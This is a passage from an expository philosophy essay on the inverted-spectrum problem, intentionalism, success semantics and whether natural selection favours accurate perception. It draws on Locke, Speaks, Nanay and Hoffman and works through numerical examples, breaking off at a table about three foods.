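# Can Behaviour Show What a Mind Represents When Its Inner States May Differ from Ours?

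## The question and the case of two perceivers with inverted colours

Philosophers have long asked how much we can learn about how the world appears to another subject from what that subject does and says. Behaviour is most of the evidence anyone has about other minds. Yet it seems that two subjects could act, speak and sort things in the same way while their inner states differed. In that case, it is unclear which facts about those states their behaviour reveals. The standard test case is a pair of people who have opposite colour experiences of the same things.

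Suppose someone looks at a ripe tomato. Her visual experience presents the world as having something red and round in front of her. This is the experience's *intentional content*. The content has an *accuracy condition*, which is what the world must be like for the experience to be correct. Here, something red and round must really be in front of her. If so, her experience is *veridical*. If she is instead looking at an unripe tomato under a red lamp, the content may be the same, but the condition fails and she misperceives. There is also something it is like for her to see the tomato, which differs from what it is like to see a cucumber. This is the experience's *phenomenal character*. (Many writers instead use the term "qualia", meaning the properties by which experiences differ in how they feel.) Ross, in *Spectrum Inversion*, makes the same distinction between a "colour-feeling" and a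 "colour-representing" aspect of experience.

In daily life the two go together so reliably that nobody needs to distinguish them. The inverted-colour case is an attempt to separate them.

### From Locke's violet to Invert and Nonvert

The case goes back to 1689, when John Locke, in *An essay concerning human understanding*, imagined two men whose organs differ in structure, so that a violet produces in one man's mind the idea that a marigold produces in the other's, and vice versa. Each man has learned to call things "blue" if they look to him the way violets do, and "yellow" if they look to him the way marigolds do. Each can tell the flowers apart, pick the one he wants and talk about them with his neighbours. Locke thought no one could ever discover the difference, because "one man's mind could not pass into another man's body" to compare the appearances. He concluded that neither man's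 words would be confused and neither man's ideas false.

That conclusion depends not only on how well both men manage but also on a theory of what ideas represent, which Locke gives in the paragraphs on either side of the passage. He held that simple ideas, such as the idea of blue, serve as marks by which we distinguish things, and that such an idea represents only the power in the object that produced it. Whatever idea a violet regularly produces in a man is then a true idea of the violet, because the violet produces it. A reader who rejects this theory can accept the story of the two men and still say that one of them is in error. Locke himself was "very apt to think" that the ideas an object produces in different minds are nearly always alike. He added that many reasons could be given for this opinion, but he gave none.

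Present-day philosophers call the two subjects *Invert* and *Nonvert*. Nonvert's colour experience is like the reader's, and Invert's differs from it by a systematic swap. Alex Byrne's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Inverted Qualia*, defines the swap using a circle of hues on which red is opposite green and blue is opposite yellow. Invert's experience of any object has the phenomenal character that Nonvert's would have if the object had the opposite hue. Reds are swapped with greens, blues with yellows, and bluish greens with yellowish reds. The inversion is *undetectable* if none of Invert's actual or possible behaviour would reveal it. It is disputed whether human colour vision is symmetrical enough to allow an undetectable inversion.

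A neutral description of the case mentions only the character of the experiences. What it is like for Invert to see a violet is what it is like for Nonvert to see a marigold. This leaves open how Invert's experience presents the violet as being. Many presentations instead describe violets as looking yellow to Invert, but "looks yellow" is naturally taken as a report of content. On that reading, Invert's experience presents the violet as yellow and is therefore wrong.

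### The argument against intentionalism

*Intentionalism*, often called representationalism, is the view that an experience's intentional content fixes its phenomenal character, or what the experience is like. Part of its appeal is that, if it is true, explaining how physical states come to have content would also explain much of conscious experience.

Jeff Speaks (2007), in *Spectrum inversion as a challenge to intentionalism*, works with a minimal version of intentionalism, on which any two experiences of the same sense that have the same content also have the same phenomenal character. A single possible pair with the same content and different characters would refute it, and Locke's story seems to show how to construct one. Speaks sets out the reasoning in steps, roughly as follows.

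1. When Invert and Nonvert look at a violet, their experiences differ in phenomenal character.
2. Neither of them misperceives the violet's colour.
3. The violet has only one colour.
4. So both experiences represent the violet as having the same colour (from 2 and 3).
5. The contents of the two experiences do not differ in any other way.
6. So the two experiences have the same content (from 4 and 5).
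7. So two experiences can have the same content and different phenomenal characters (from 1 and 6).

The argument is valid, so an intentionalist has to reject one of its four premises, and her choice determines what she says about Invert. If she rejects step 2, she says that Invert misperceives the violet. If she rejects step 3 or step 5, she says that Invert accurately perceives a different property from the one Nonvert perceives. On the first option, this is a colour that the violet has only relative to perceivers like Invert; on the second, it is an "appearance property" that the violet has in addition to its colour. If she rejects step 1, she says that no such case is possible, because two subjects who were alike enough to share the content would share the character too. The philosopher Ned Block accepts all four premises and says that Invert's experience has the same content as Nonvert's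 and differs only in how it feels.

These verdicts do not reliably show whether a philosopher accepts intentionalism. Sydney Shoemaker, in *Content, Character, and Color II*, grants that inverted subjects could be equally good perceivers of the colours. He agrees that the standard form of intentionalism cannot survive this, and concludes that we need a better form, the one with appearance properties. The argument also does not require the inversion to be undetectable. As Byrne points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it would still work if Invert and Nonvert differed in some of their behaviour, so long as neither was misperceiving.

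The argument therefore depends mostly on step 2. Defenders of this step point out that Invert copes as well as Nonvert does, that the colours of things have reliably caused her inner states since birth, and that she and Nonvert share a language in which both correctly call violets "blue". They also argue from symmetry.

### The parity argument

Invert discriminates and identifies things as well as Nonvert does. If she knew of the difference between them, she could accuse Nonvert of getting colours wrong with as much support as anyone has for accusing her. Any reason to think one of them is in error seems to be equally a reason to think the other is, so it would be arbitrary to single out Invert, and the natural conclusion is that neither is in error.

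A milder version of this situation occurs among people with normal colour vision. In a 1968 experiment described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hurvich and colleagues asked 50 such people to locate unique green, the green that looks neither bluish nor yellowish. Their answers ranged from 490 to 520 nanometres, although a light 15 nanometres to either side of a person's unique green looks distinctly bluish or yellowish to that person. Block (1999), in *Jack and Jill have shifted spectra*, adds that there is reason to think such shifts vary with gender, race and age, and that they can serve some of the same philosophical purposes as full inversions. The charge of arbitrariness is strong in these cases, because few people would want to say that only one sex or age group sees the true colours. Such shifts do show up in behaviour, though, so they bear on step 2 and not on what an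 undetectable inversion would imply.

Speaks (2009), in *Spectrum inversion and intentionalism*, observes that the symmetry in the parity argument shows only that Invert misrepresents if and only if Nonvert does, so both could be wrong. A philosopher who thinks that physical objects have no colours will say that both are, and can keep intentionalism.

There may also be a fact about which subject is wrong even if we have no reason to pick out either one. David Armstrong argued for this in a passage that Ross discusses. If a population were split evenly between people like Invert and people like Nonvert, counting people would not show which half was right. Armstrong held that one half would still be misrepresenting colours, because a thing's colour does not depend on anyone's mind. Similarly, when two equally credible witnesses contradict each other, we do not infer that both have spoken truly.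 This comparison supports Armstrong only if colours are as independent of perceivers as the events that witnesses report, which is itself disputed. Ross thinks the charge of misperception is hard to establish without an independent theory of colour or of mental representation, and that any such theory will be controversial.

The charge also has an uncomfortable implication for the rest of us, whom Nonvert stands in for. If Invert could be wrong about every colour for her whole life without any sign of it, then Nonvert could be too. This does not refute the charge, since we cannot rule out undetected error just because it would be unwelcome.

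Parity also covers only what the two subjects have in common. In the usual version of the case they behave alike, but their visual systems may still differ in their inner workings or origins. Someone who thinks that content depends on such facts can hold that the symmetry is superficial. How much the parity argument proves therefore depends on how behaviour is related to content.

### Fixing content and being evidence of content

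Two claims about the relation between behaviour and content are often confused. The first is that behaviour *fixes* content, meaning that any two subjects who are alike in all their behaviour and dispositions to behave are necessarily alike in what their experiences represent. The second is that behaviour is *evidence* of content, meaning that what a subject does makes some hypotheses about her content more probable than others. Behaviour could be evidence of content without fixing it, just as smoke is evidence of fire but does not guarantee that there is one. A subject's full range of dispositions might also fix her content even if the small part anyone has observed told us very little about it.

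Arguments from inversion usually concern the first kind of claim. Speaks (2007), in *Intentionalist reply 1*, remarks that there is more than one inverted-spectrum scenario. Each version holds some class of properties constant between Invert and Nonvert and asks whether phenomenal character could still vary. A conclusion about intentionalism requires the further premise that the properties held constant fix content. If behaviour fixed content, two behaviourally identical subjects with inverted experiences would be enough to refute intentionalism. Speaks calls the premise, "to put it mildly, controversial".

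The second claim is a matter of probability, and it can be stated exactly. For two rival hypotheses and a piece of evidence,

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The prior odds are the probability of the first hypothesis divided by that of the second before considering the evidence, and the posterior odds are the same ratio afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the first hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. Evidence favours the hypothesis that makes it more probable, and a likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

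Suppose a subject sees two cards, one blue and one yellow, identical except in colour and placed left or right at random. She has to pick the blue one, and she does so twenty times in a row. If she were guessing blindly, the probability of this would be one half to the twentieth power, or 1 in 1,048,576. If she can tell the colours apart but makes a mistake in one trial in a hundred, the probability is 0.99 to the twentieth power, or about 0.82. The likelihood ratio is roughly 860,000 to 1 in favour of colour vision. An observer who initially thought blind guessing a thousand times more probable than colour vision would now have to think colour vision about 860 times more probable.

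We can divide the hypothesis that the subject has colour vision into two, one where the subject is like Nonvert and one where the subject is like Invert. The starting probabilities below are arbitrary.

| Hypothesis | Probability before | Probability of twenty correct choices | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| She guesses blindly | 50% | about 0.000001 | about 1 in 860,000 |
| She sees colours as Nonvert does | 40% | 0.82 | 80% |
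| She sees colours as Invert does | 10% | 0.82 | 20% |

The evidence almost rules out guessing and makes both of the other hypotheses more probable. The odds between those two remain four to one, and twenty million further trials would not change them, because Invert and Nonvert are equally likely to choose correctly on every trial. The same holds for two hypotheses about content. If Invert's experience presents the blue card as yellow, while Nonvert's presents it as blue, the choices show that the subject's experience distinguishes the cards, but not which colour it assigns to which card.

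Only the prior odds remain, and even early writers disagreed about them. Locke thought that people's colour experiences are mostly alike. The French philosopher Nicolas Malebranche, writing some fifteen years earlier, doubted that many people have exactly the same sensations of red, yellow and blue. If such differences are undetectable, their contemporaries' behaviour could not have settled the disagreement, but biological evidence might. Some philosophers argue that other people's biological similarity to oneself is a reason to expect similar experiences. This similarity need not be equally likely with and without an inversion, since an inversion presumably requires some physical difference in the eye or brain.

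The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records a more direct argument that an intentionalist may make. People tell us that tomatoes look red to them, and we are normally entitled to believe them. If looking red fixes what the experience is like, then we know what their experience is like. This argument does not change the likelihoods, because Invert would say the same words. It relies on the presumption that people are generally right about how things look to them, which makes a misperceiving Invert improbable from the outset. That presumption may well be reasonable, but it belongs in the prior odds.

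A likelihood ratio of 1 also doesn't count against *behaviourism about content*, the view that behaviour fixes content. On this view, behaviourally identical subjects never differ in what they represent, so there are no rival hypotheses about their content to compare.

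## Success in action as evidence of accurate perception

The simplest reason to think that Invert sees colours correctly is that she acts successfully on what she sees. She picks ripe fruit, stops at red lights and finds her own coat on a crowded rack. In *Intentionalism and the inverted spectrum*, Speaks (2006) discusses this as the argument from "getting around in the world", which we can set out in four steps.

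1. Invert uses her colour vision to find, avoid, tell apart and group things as well as Nonvert does.
2. If one subject perceived the colours of things accurately and another did not, the second would get around less well.
3. Nonvert perceives the colours of things accurately.
4. So Invert perceives them accurately too.

The argument is valid, and most doubts about it concern step 2. Like the argument against intentionalism, it does not require an undetectable inversion because, as Speaks points out, two people whose colour experiences are merely shifted could act equally successfully.

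Speaks finds the argument in Locke, who observed that each of his two men could use his own appearances "to distinguish Things for his Use". In a passage Speaks quotes, Shoemaker reaches the same verdict for a different reason, which is that both subjects get the same information about a tomato. This reason concerns causes, and it would hold even if one subject were paralysed.

Some psychologists have tied accuracy more closely to coping. In *Ecological Psychology*, Shaw, Turvey and Mace (1982) took the practical success of action guided by perception as their central problem, and argued that no theory could explain it without some form of realism about what animals perceive. They called an animal's experience veridical if it is good enough for the animal to live and reproduce. On that definition step 2 is nearly a truism, but the conclusion is then only that Invert's vision serves her needs,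 which nobody disputes. They added that such experience is not "correct" in any absolute sense, and they denied that perceptions can be true or false at all. Their view therefore does not support the claim that Invert's experience meets its accuracy condition.

Speaks rejects the argument because he finds it plausible that the truth of a person's beliefs depends on more than their practical usefulness. Still, step 2 is appealing, because someone who is often wrong about where the furniture is will usually bump into it. Papineau (1993), in *The Teleological Theory of Representation*, describes the pattern of explanation behind this thought, in which a person gets a result because she wants it and correctly believes that a certain action will produce it. The coping argument reverses this explanation by inferring accuracy from success, which is reasonable when success would otherwise be improbable.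 A long run of successful reaches, like the twenty correct choices between cards, all but rules out random error, but it is much weaker evidence against systematic error.

### Errors that cancel out

An action can succeed because two errors cancel each other. *Still Unsuccessful* (González de Prado Salas, 2018) gives the example of a traveller who wrongly believes that the four o'clock train leaves at five. His watch is an hour fast, so he catches the train.

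In perception, a pair of errors like this could be permanent. Suppose a woman sees everything 10 cm too far to the right, so that a cup 30 cm to her right looks 40 cm away. A separate fault in her motor system sends her arm 10 cm to the left of where she sees things. Her hand lands at 30 cm, on the cup, and it would land on the cup wherever we put it.

The woman's errors in seeing and reaching can be any size as long as they cancel out. Let *x* be the position of a thing, *f*(*x*) the position at which she sees it, and *g*(*v*) the place her arm goes when she sees a thing at *v*. She succeeds every time if *g*(*f*(*x*)) = *x* for every *x*. We can therefore choose any *f* that has an inverse and let *g* be that inverse. In the table, distances are in centimetres, and negative numbers are to the left.

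| Where she sees a thing at *x* | Where her arm goes for a thing seen at *v* | Where she sees a cup at 30 | Where her hand lands |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x* | *v* | 30 | 30 |
| *x* + 10 | *v* − 10 | 40 | 30 |
| 2*x* | *v* ÷ 2 | 60 | 30 |
| −*x* | −*v* | −30 | 30 |

The last row is a mirror reversal, which would raise further questions about how left and right look to someone who had lived with it since birth. The woman's hand does not miss in any of the rows. She also cannot detect the error by watching her hand. When it touches the cup in the second row, she sees the hand and cup touching, but both appear 10 cm too far to the right. Measuring with a ruler would not help, because she sees the ruler in the wrong place too.

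Since all four hypotheses make success equally probable, success cannot favour one of them over another. Learning can make two faults cancel exactly, so the match need not be the extraordinary coincidence it would be if the faults were independent, and the first hypothesis does not start with a great advantage for that reason. *Success semantics* (Nanay 2012) describes a science-exhibition demonstration in which visitors put on goggles that shift everything they see to the left and try to throw a basketball into a basket. Their first throws go to the left of it, but after several attempts they score. When they take the goggles off, they miss again and have to relearn the throw.

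Practice can thus adjust a movement to a visual shift. If infants learn to reach in a similar way, a child born with shifted vision would acquire the compensating adjustment while learning to reach. First attempts are better evidence of accuracy than practised ones, because practice has not yet compensated for any visual error. Even so, an animal that succeeds at its first attempt may have inherited both a visual error and the adjustment that compensates for it. Evolutionary versions of the coping argument have to take this possibility into account.

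Accurate action and inaccurate experience may also occur together in ordinary people. Most people judge a poker chip surrounded by smaller chips to be larger than a chip of the same size surrounded by larger ones. Nanay cites a 1995 experiment by Aglioti and colleagues in which this illusion hardly affected how wide people opened their fingers to pick up the chip. Franz and others have questioned the conditions of such experiments, and the issue is unsettled. If the finding is right, an accurate grip does not show that the chip looks its true size to the person grasping it.

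### Whether the compensating subject misperceives

So far the example has assumed that the woman sees the cup at 40 cm. A critic may ask what makes this true, since her visual state occurs when a cup is at 30 cm and sends her hand to 30 cm. Perhaps the state represents the cup as being at 30 cm, and we have misdescribed it.

If the owner of the watch that is an hour fast knows this and always subtracts an hour, he is never late. The watch is still wrong, because its numerals stand for hours by a public convention that his habit does not change. Someone with a blank clock dial might instead scratch one mark where the hand points at breakfast and another where it points at lunch. These marks are not wrong just because they differ from those on a shop-bought clock. Whether the woman misperceives the cup depends on whether her visual states are more like numerals, with a meaning independent of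 how she uses them, or more like the scratched marks.

Her other behaviour may help show whether she misperceives the cup's distance. If only her arm compensates, she will say that the cup is 40 cm away when it is 30, and she will walk to the wrong side of it. These failures are good evidence that she sees the cup in the wrong place and that her arm corrects for this. If her speech, her walking and everything else she does also compensate, her behaviour will contain no such failures, and anyone who still thinks that she misperceives must appeal to something else. They might say that her experience of the cup has the same felt character as our experience of a cup 40 cm away. But to infer that her experience presents the cup as 40 cm away, they must assume that experiences with the same character have the same content, which many opponents of intentionalism deny.

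### Why colour is a harder case than position

An error about position spoils an action unless something compensates for it, but an error about colour often does no harm even without compensation. Seeing a cup at 40 cm is a reason to reach 40 cm, whereas seeing a fruit as green is not a reason to do anything in particular with it until one has learned which fruits taste good. Invert learned this by eating fruit, as everyone does. She found that fruits that look one way to her are sweet and those that look another way are sour. This works equally well whichever look goes with which fruit, because she only needs to tell them apart.

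This weakens step 2 considerably. If we suppose that someone constantly misperceives position, we must also suppose a matching adjustment to explain their success, but if we suppose that Invert constantly misperceives colour, we need only the kind of learning that we already attribute to Nonvert. Success is therefore weaker evidence of accuracy for colour than for position, even before we consider how improbable the inversion is.

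There are exceptions. If a species of bird were born with a tendency to avoid whatever looks red, and we inverted a chick's colour experience but left the tendency alone, the chick would avoid green things the first time it saw them. Colour also guides some actions through resemblance, as when a person who likes red berries tries an orange one before a blue one. A jumbled reassignment of colours would disrupt such guesses, but Invert's swap would not, because it keeps neighbouring hues next to each other.

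### Success semantics

A defender of step 2 can argue more boldly that success is part of what gives a state its content. According to *success semantics*, a belief's content depends on the conditions in which actions based on it would succeed. If so, a subject whose supposed errors always cancelled out would not be in error.

The idea comes from the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who in 1927 considered a chicken that avoids certain caterpillars. Avoiding them is useful if, and only if, they are poisonous. As Nanay relates, Ramsey suggested that we might call a set of actions a belief that *p* if the actions are useful if, and only if, *p* is true. The belief would then be true if the actions are useful.

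J. T. Whyte turned this suggestion into a general theory in 1990. He held that a belief's truth condition is the condition that guarantees that acting on the belief will satisfy whatever desire it combines with. Suppose someone believes that the biscuits are in the cupboard. If she wants a biscuit, she opens the cupboard, and if she wants to keep the biscuits from her children, she locks it. Both actions get her what she wants if the biscuits are in the cupboard, so their being there is the belief's truth condition.

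Whyte's theory allows for mistakes. *Success Semantics* (Shojaeenejad, 2017) gives the example of a man who mistakes a cat for a dog on a dark night and puts out dog food. His belief is about a dog because his action would have satisfied his desire if the animal had been a dog. One lucky success also doesn't make a belief true. Papineau explains that the truth condition must guarantee success for every belief of the same type, so the traveller's belief about the train remains false even though he catches it.

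When Invert sees a ripe tomato, she goes into a state that leads her to pick it if she wants a red one and to leave it if she wants a green one. Each action satisfies the corresponding desire if the tomato is red. On Whyte's principle, she therefore believes that it is red, as Nonvert does. The same reasoning applies to the woman with the compensating arm. If everything she does compensates, she correctly believes that the cup is at 30 cm.

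These results are about belief, but step 2 concerns perception. Shojaeenejad limits his defence of the theory to states such as beliefs, desires and intentions, and leaves subjective experiences for later work. A person who has worn the shifting goggles for an hour may know where the basket is even though it still looks further to the left. An intentionalist could similarly say that Invert has learned to form true beliefs about the colours of things from experiences that misrepresent those colours. To rule this out, a defender of the coping argument would have to extend success semantics from beliefs to the experiences they are based on.

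### Reassigning beliefs and desires together

Whyte's principle explains what beliefs represent by assuming that we know what would satisfy a desire. But what a desire is for is also a question of content. We could define it as the result the desire would bring about if the beliefs behind the action were true, but that definition depends on what those beliefs represent. Papineau compares the situation to a single equation with two unknowns. The theory requires only that actions based on true beliefs satisfy the desires behind them. If one assignment of contents meets this requirement, so does any other that makes the same swaps in both beliefs and desires.

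When Invert chooses a ripe tomato, for example, the natural interpretation is that she wants a red tomato and believes this one is red. We could instead say that she wants a green tomato and believes this one is green. The second interpretation also meets the requirement, since she would get what she wanted if her belief were true. On that interpretation, her belief is false and she takes home a tomato she did not want. Her behaviour is the same on both interpretations.

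This objection also casts doubt on step 1 of the coping argument. We count Invert's choices as successes because we assume she wants what Nonvert wants. If we may reassign her desires along with her perceptions, her behaviour does not even show that she copes.

Whyte replied in 1991 that we can identify the objects of some basic desires without mentioning beliefs. The object of such a desire is whatever makes the desire go away in a way that leads the agent to repeat what she did. The desire's disappearance is not enough by itself. As *Whyte on Desire Fulfilment Conditions* points out, a pint of sour milk may end a desire for food, but nobody will seek out sour milk when next hungry. This reply counts against the strange interpretation of Invert, because she is content with her red tomatoes and keeps buying them.

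Cases like imitation chocolate are harder, because the imitation can satisfy and reinforce a desire for chocolate as well as the real thing does. Shojaeenejad therefore starts from desires for sensations, such as a chocolate-like taste, which an imitation does provide. He uses these to fix the contents of a first set of beliefs, uses those beliefs to fix the contents of more complex desires, and so on. Papineau doubts that reinforcement is the right place to start. He often satisfies his desire for chocolate by going to the corner shop, but he has never come to want to visit the shop for its own sake. In his view, some process of selection favoured a desire because it produced a certain result, and that result is what the desire is for. If he is right, behaviour fixes what Invert wants only together with facts about her history or her ancestors'.

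### Actions that depend on many beliefs

Another objection is that no belief produces an action by itself. Shojaeenejad imagines someone who correctly believes that he owns a laptop and goes home to use it, having forgotten that he left it with a friend. His true belief does not guarantee success, because he also acts on the false belief that the laptop is at home. If we add the condition that the agent's other beliefs must be true, we are using truth to explain truth.

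Whyte and Papineau reply that we should assign truth conditions to all of a subject's beliefs at once, as we solve simultaneous equations. Shojaeenejad illustrates the method with the belief that a nearby shop is a bakery. Combined with a desire for bread and beliefs about opening hours and prices, this belief leads the agent to go to the shop with some money. Combined with a desire to learn a recipe and the belief that a friend works there, it leads him to phone the friend. The success of each action depends on different further conditions, but both depend on the shop being a bakery, so that is what the belief represents. The method also reveals errors that cancel each other out, provided that each sometimes affects action without the other. The traveller, for example, will miss his train on a day when he relies on the station clock. If two errors always affect action together, the method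 cannot distinguish them from a pair of accurate states.

Someone whose beliefs are all true may still fail because of something she has never thought about. For example, she may rightly believe that the biscuits are in the cupboard but fail to get them because the door has jammed. Whyte answered that anyone who acts also believes that nothing will get in the way, and that this belief is false here. Nanay objects that a person can act without believing that nothing will get in the way, as we often do when we are unsure of success. He adds that if we define the extra belief as whatever would make success certain, the theory becomes true by definition and uninformative.

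González de Prado Salas thinks this last charge is too quick, since we could still compare different actions and look for what they have in common. But he worries that the comparison may never isolate the right condition. Suppose a cook who believes that the water in a pot is boiling might use it to cook pasta or to calibrate a thermometer to 100°C. Rotten pasta would spoil only the first project, and a lot of salt in the water would spoil only the second, so we can exclude both factors from the content of her belief. Very low air pressure would spoil both, however, because the water would boil at a much lower temperature. Unless she is also disposed to use boiling water for something that the pressure doesn't affect, her belief will count as partly about the pressure. The problem is worst for young children and animals, who may act on a given belief in only a few ways.

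The theory also has trouble with partial beliefs. *Success Semantics and Partial Belief* (2014) describes Ida, who is only 50 per cent confident that *p*. She accepts a free bet that pays her $500 if *p* is false, so her action succeeds only if *p*, which she half believes, is false. Papineau answers such problems by deriving truth conditions only from full beliefs.

### Nanay's narrower version

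Nanay thinks these objections defeat success semantics as a theory of all beliefs, but he keeps it for what he calls *pragmatic representations*, the mental states that immediately precede and guide an action. To pick up an apple, for example, a person has to represent its position, size and weight to know where to reach, how wide to open her hand and how hard to lift.

He also gives up the guarantee of success. A correct pragmatic representation only makes success more likely, whatever else is going on in the agent's mind. Its correctness condition is the condition that makes the action it guides more likely to succeed. That action must not be part of a larger action that the representation also makes more likely to succeed in the same way. When someone grasps an apple, for example, the relevant action is the grasping, of which reaching is only a part. Her other false beliefs and the possibility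 that the apple will explode do not matter here.

Nanay also holds that these representations can vary independently of experience. When the visitors take off their goggles and relearn the throw, he says, they experience the basket in front of them throughout and their beliefs about it do not change. Only the representation that guides the throw changes. If he is right, then even where success fixes a content, it may not be the content of the experience, which is what intentionalism is about. Foxall and Pinheiro (2022), in *On the empirical psychology of success semantics for pragmatic representations*, object that scientists could establish what a pragmatic representation represents only through the subject's beliefs, which they would have to learn from what she says.

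González de Prado Salas argues that Nanay's theory does not pick out a single content. He imagines a frog in the northern hemisphere that shoots its tongue at a fly. The frog is more likely to succeed if the fly is exactly where the frog aims. But it is also more likely to succeed if the fly is slightly to the right of that point, since the tongue may stray, or if the fly is anywhere in the northern hemisphere. Nanay could say that the frog represents whichever condition raises the probability most, but then the frog would also have to represent that there is no wind, no falling leaves and no other obstacle. It seems that we cannot tell from the tongue's success precisely where the frog represents the fly as being.

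### Differences that matter for the action

If the woman with the compensating arm always puts her hand exactly on the cup, and has only her eyes to go by, then her vision must distinguish between the cup's different positions, whatever errors it contains. If she saw the cup in the same way at two different positions, *x* and *y*, then *f*(*x*) would equal *f*(*y*), her arm would go to the same place both times, and at least one reach would miss.

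If a reach succeeds whenever the hand lands within 4 cm of the cup's centre, one movement can work for two positions up to 8 cm apart. Perfect success then shows only that her visual states differ for positions more than 8 cm apart. Smaller cups would require finer differences. For any subject, including a language model that finds its way through a network of streets, success at a task requires sensitivity only to differences that call for different actions.

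Success at a colour task may require very little of perception. A person sorting ripe tomatoes from unripe ones needs only two kinds of visual state, one for each pile. If the ripe tomatoes are also darker, she could sort them perfectly without seeing any colours. To test whether she is using hue, an experimenter has to make some of the unripe tomatoes just as dark as the ripe ones.

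## Whether natural selection favours accurate perception

The argument from getting around in the world also has an evolutionary form. Animals that misperceived cliffs, predators and food would have left fewer offspring than those that perceived them correctly. We inherited our senses from animals that did leave offspring, so our perception is probably accurate in most respects. The philosopher W. V. Quine remarked in 1969 that creatures whose inductions are always wrong have "a pathetic but praiseworthy tendency to die out before reproducing their kind". Nanay (2023), in *The selective advantage of representing correctly*, finds much the same thought in Daniel Dennett, Jerry Fodor and several others.

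But selection acts on perception only through what animals do, so it can preserve errors that cancel each other out. In Nanay's example, someone mistakes a chocolate cake for a tiger but still eats it because they believe tigers are delicious.

### Errors that pay

Selection can also favour errors that nothing corrects. Stephen Stich argued that it is often better to be safe and wrong than sorry, and Nanay illustrates this with two mice. The nervous mouse runs from anything that approaches, while the calmer one runs only from things that smell like a cat and have visible whiskers. Suppose that one approaching thing in a hundred is a cat, that running away uses 1 unit of energy, and that being caught is equivalent to losing 1,000. Suppose also that the calmer mouse never runs from anything harmless but overlooks one cat in five and is caught. Over a hundred approaches, the nervous mouse loses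 100 units and the calmer one loses about 201 on average. The nervous mouse does better even though 99 of the 100 things it runs from are harmless. If running used 3 units instead, the nervous mouse would lose 300 and do worse than the calmer one.

It isn't obvious which mouse is more accurate. Peter Godfrey-Smith distinguishes how likely a belief is to be true when an animal has it from how likely the animal is to have the belief when it would be true. The nervous mouse detects every cat, but only 1 per cent of its alarms are true, whereas the calmer mouse detects 80 per cent of cats and raises no false alarms. Because different environments reward different kinds of reliability, Nanay concludes that selection does not favour correct representation in general. He makes an exception for pragmatic representations, because an action guided by an incorrect one tends to fail. Yet the woman whose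 arm compensates for her shifted vision succeeds, so the exception holds only if we count her action-guiding representation as correct.

### Hoffman's foraging games

The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman once accepted the evolutionary argument. On the website Edge, he says he now thinks perception is useful because it is *not* accurate. His *interface theory* compares perception to a computer desktop. An icon's colour and position do not depict anything inside the computer, but they let us use it without knowing about its circuits. Hoffman thinks we should likewise take our perception of a cliff seriously and keep away from the edge, but not take it literally.

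*Natural selection and veridical perceptions* (Mark, Marion and Hoffman, 2010) tests the evolutionary argument with simulated animals that compete for territory. The simplest game has three territories, each with between 1 and 100 units of food. A "truth" animal sees exactly how much food each territory has. A "simple" animal sees a territory as green if its food exceeds some threshold and as red otherwise, and it picks a green one if it can. Each animal's score is the food it gets minus a penalty for the information it uses. The simple animal uses 3 bits, one yes-or-no answer per territory, and the truth animal uses about 20. The simple animal also chooses first because it has less to process.

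One bit of information per territory greatly improves an animal's choice. An animal choosing at random would get 50.5 units on average, and the best of three territories has 75.5 on average. A simple animal that chooses first and uses the best threshold, about 58, gets roughly 70 by Mark and colleagues' formulas. Simple animals drive truthful ones to extinction at most thresholds. At the best threshold they do so even if there is no penalty for gathering information, because they choose first. Truthful animals win only if the threshold is badly placed and the penalty is also small.

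The simple animal still perceives something true, since every green territory has more food than every red one. To remove this remaining accuracy, Mark and colleagues ran a second game in which a moderate amount of the resource is most beneficial. They added two strategies with three percepts each. The "critical realist" strategy orders its percepts by quantity, so that red, yellow and green stand for increasing amounts. The "interface" strategy groups quantities by how much they benefit the animal, so that very small and very large amounts both look red.

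Truthful animals win this game if getting information doesn't reduce their payoff. If it reduces their average payoff by more than about 4.3 per cent, the interface animals drive both other types to extinction. This threshold falls to 2.8 per cent with 30 territories and to 0.5 per cent with 30 resources.

The truthful animals lose because they are penalised for gathering more detail than they need, so their loss does not show that accurate perception is itself a disadvantage. The comparison between the two three-percept strategies is fairer, because both incur the same information penalty. Even without that penalty, an interface animal competing against other interface animals gets 61.8 on average, while a critical realist competing against them gets 59.1. Mark and colleagues say that selection *can* eliminate truthful perception but need not always do so.

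### A frog with two percepts

Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, describe a frog whose eggs hatch best in moderately salty water. We can use this example to work out why the interface strategy has an advantage. Let the salt level in a pool range from 0 to 100, with every level equally common. A pool at 50 is worth 100 points, and the value falls evenly to 0 at either end. The frog must choose between two pools picked at random, and it has only two percepts.

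Suppose one percept covers pools below 50 and the other covers pools above 50. Low and high pools are each worth 50 points on average, so a frog that relies on these percepts does no better than one choosing blindly.

Suppose that one percept covers middling pools, from 25 to 75, and the other covers both extremes. Middling pools are worth 75 points on average and extreme pools 25. At least one of the two pools is middling three times out of four, so the frog averages 0.75 × 75 + 0.25 × 25 = 62.5 points. A frog that saw the exact amount of salt would average only slightly more, 66.7.

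Moving the first frog's boundary to 25 helps it a little, because it can then avoid the least salty pools and get 56.25 points, the most any single boundary allows. With a third percept, it could distinguish low, middling and high pools, prefer the middling ones and get 62.5 points, and its percepts would still keep the order of the quantities. The interface strategy's advantage here is that it gets the same score with two percepts instead of three.

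### The "fitness beats truth" theorem

Hoffman's group later tried to show that the result does not depend on the details of particular games. *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, by Prakash, Stephens and colleagues, presents a theorem about an animal with a fixed set of percepts. Each state of the world produces these percepts with certain probabilities, and each state has a fitness value, the benefit of choosing something in that state. The animal has information about these probabilities and values, and about how common each state is, and can use it in two ways.

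- With the *Truth* strategy, the animal works out the single most probable state for each percept. It then chooses the option whose most probable state has the highest fitness.
- With the *Fitness-only* strategy, it works out the average fitness of all the states that might have produced each percept, weighted by their probabilities. It then chooses the option with the highest average.

Prakash and colleagues give an example with three foods that can look either of two ways.

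| Food | How common it is | Chance that it looks A | Chance that it looks B | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1/7 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 20 |
| Second | 3/7 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 4 |
| Third | 3/7 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 3 |

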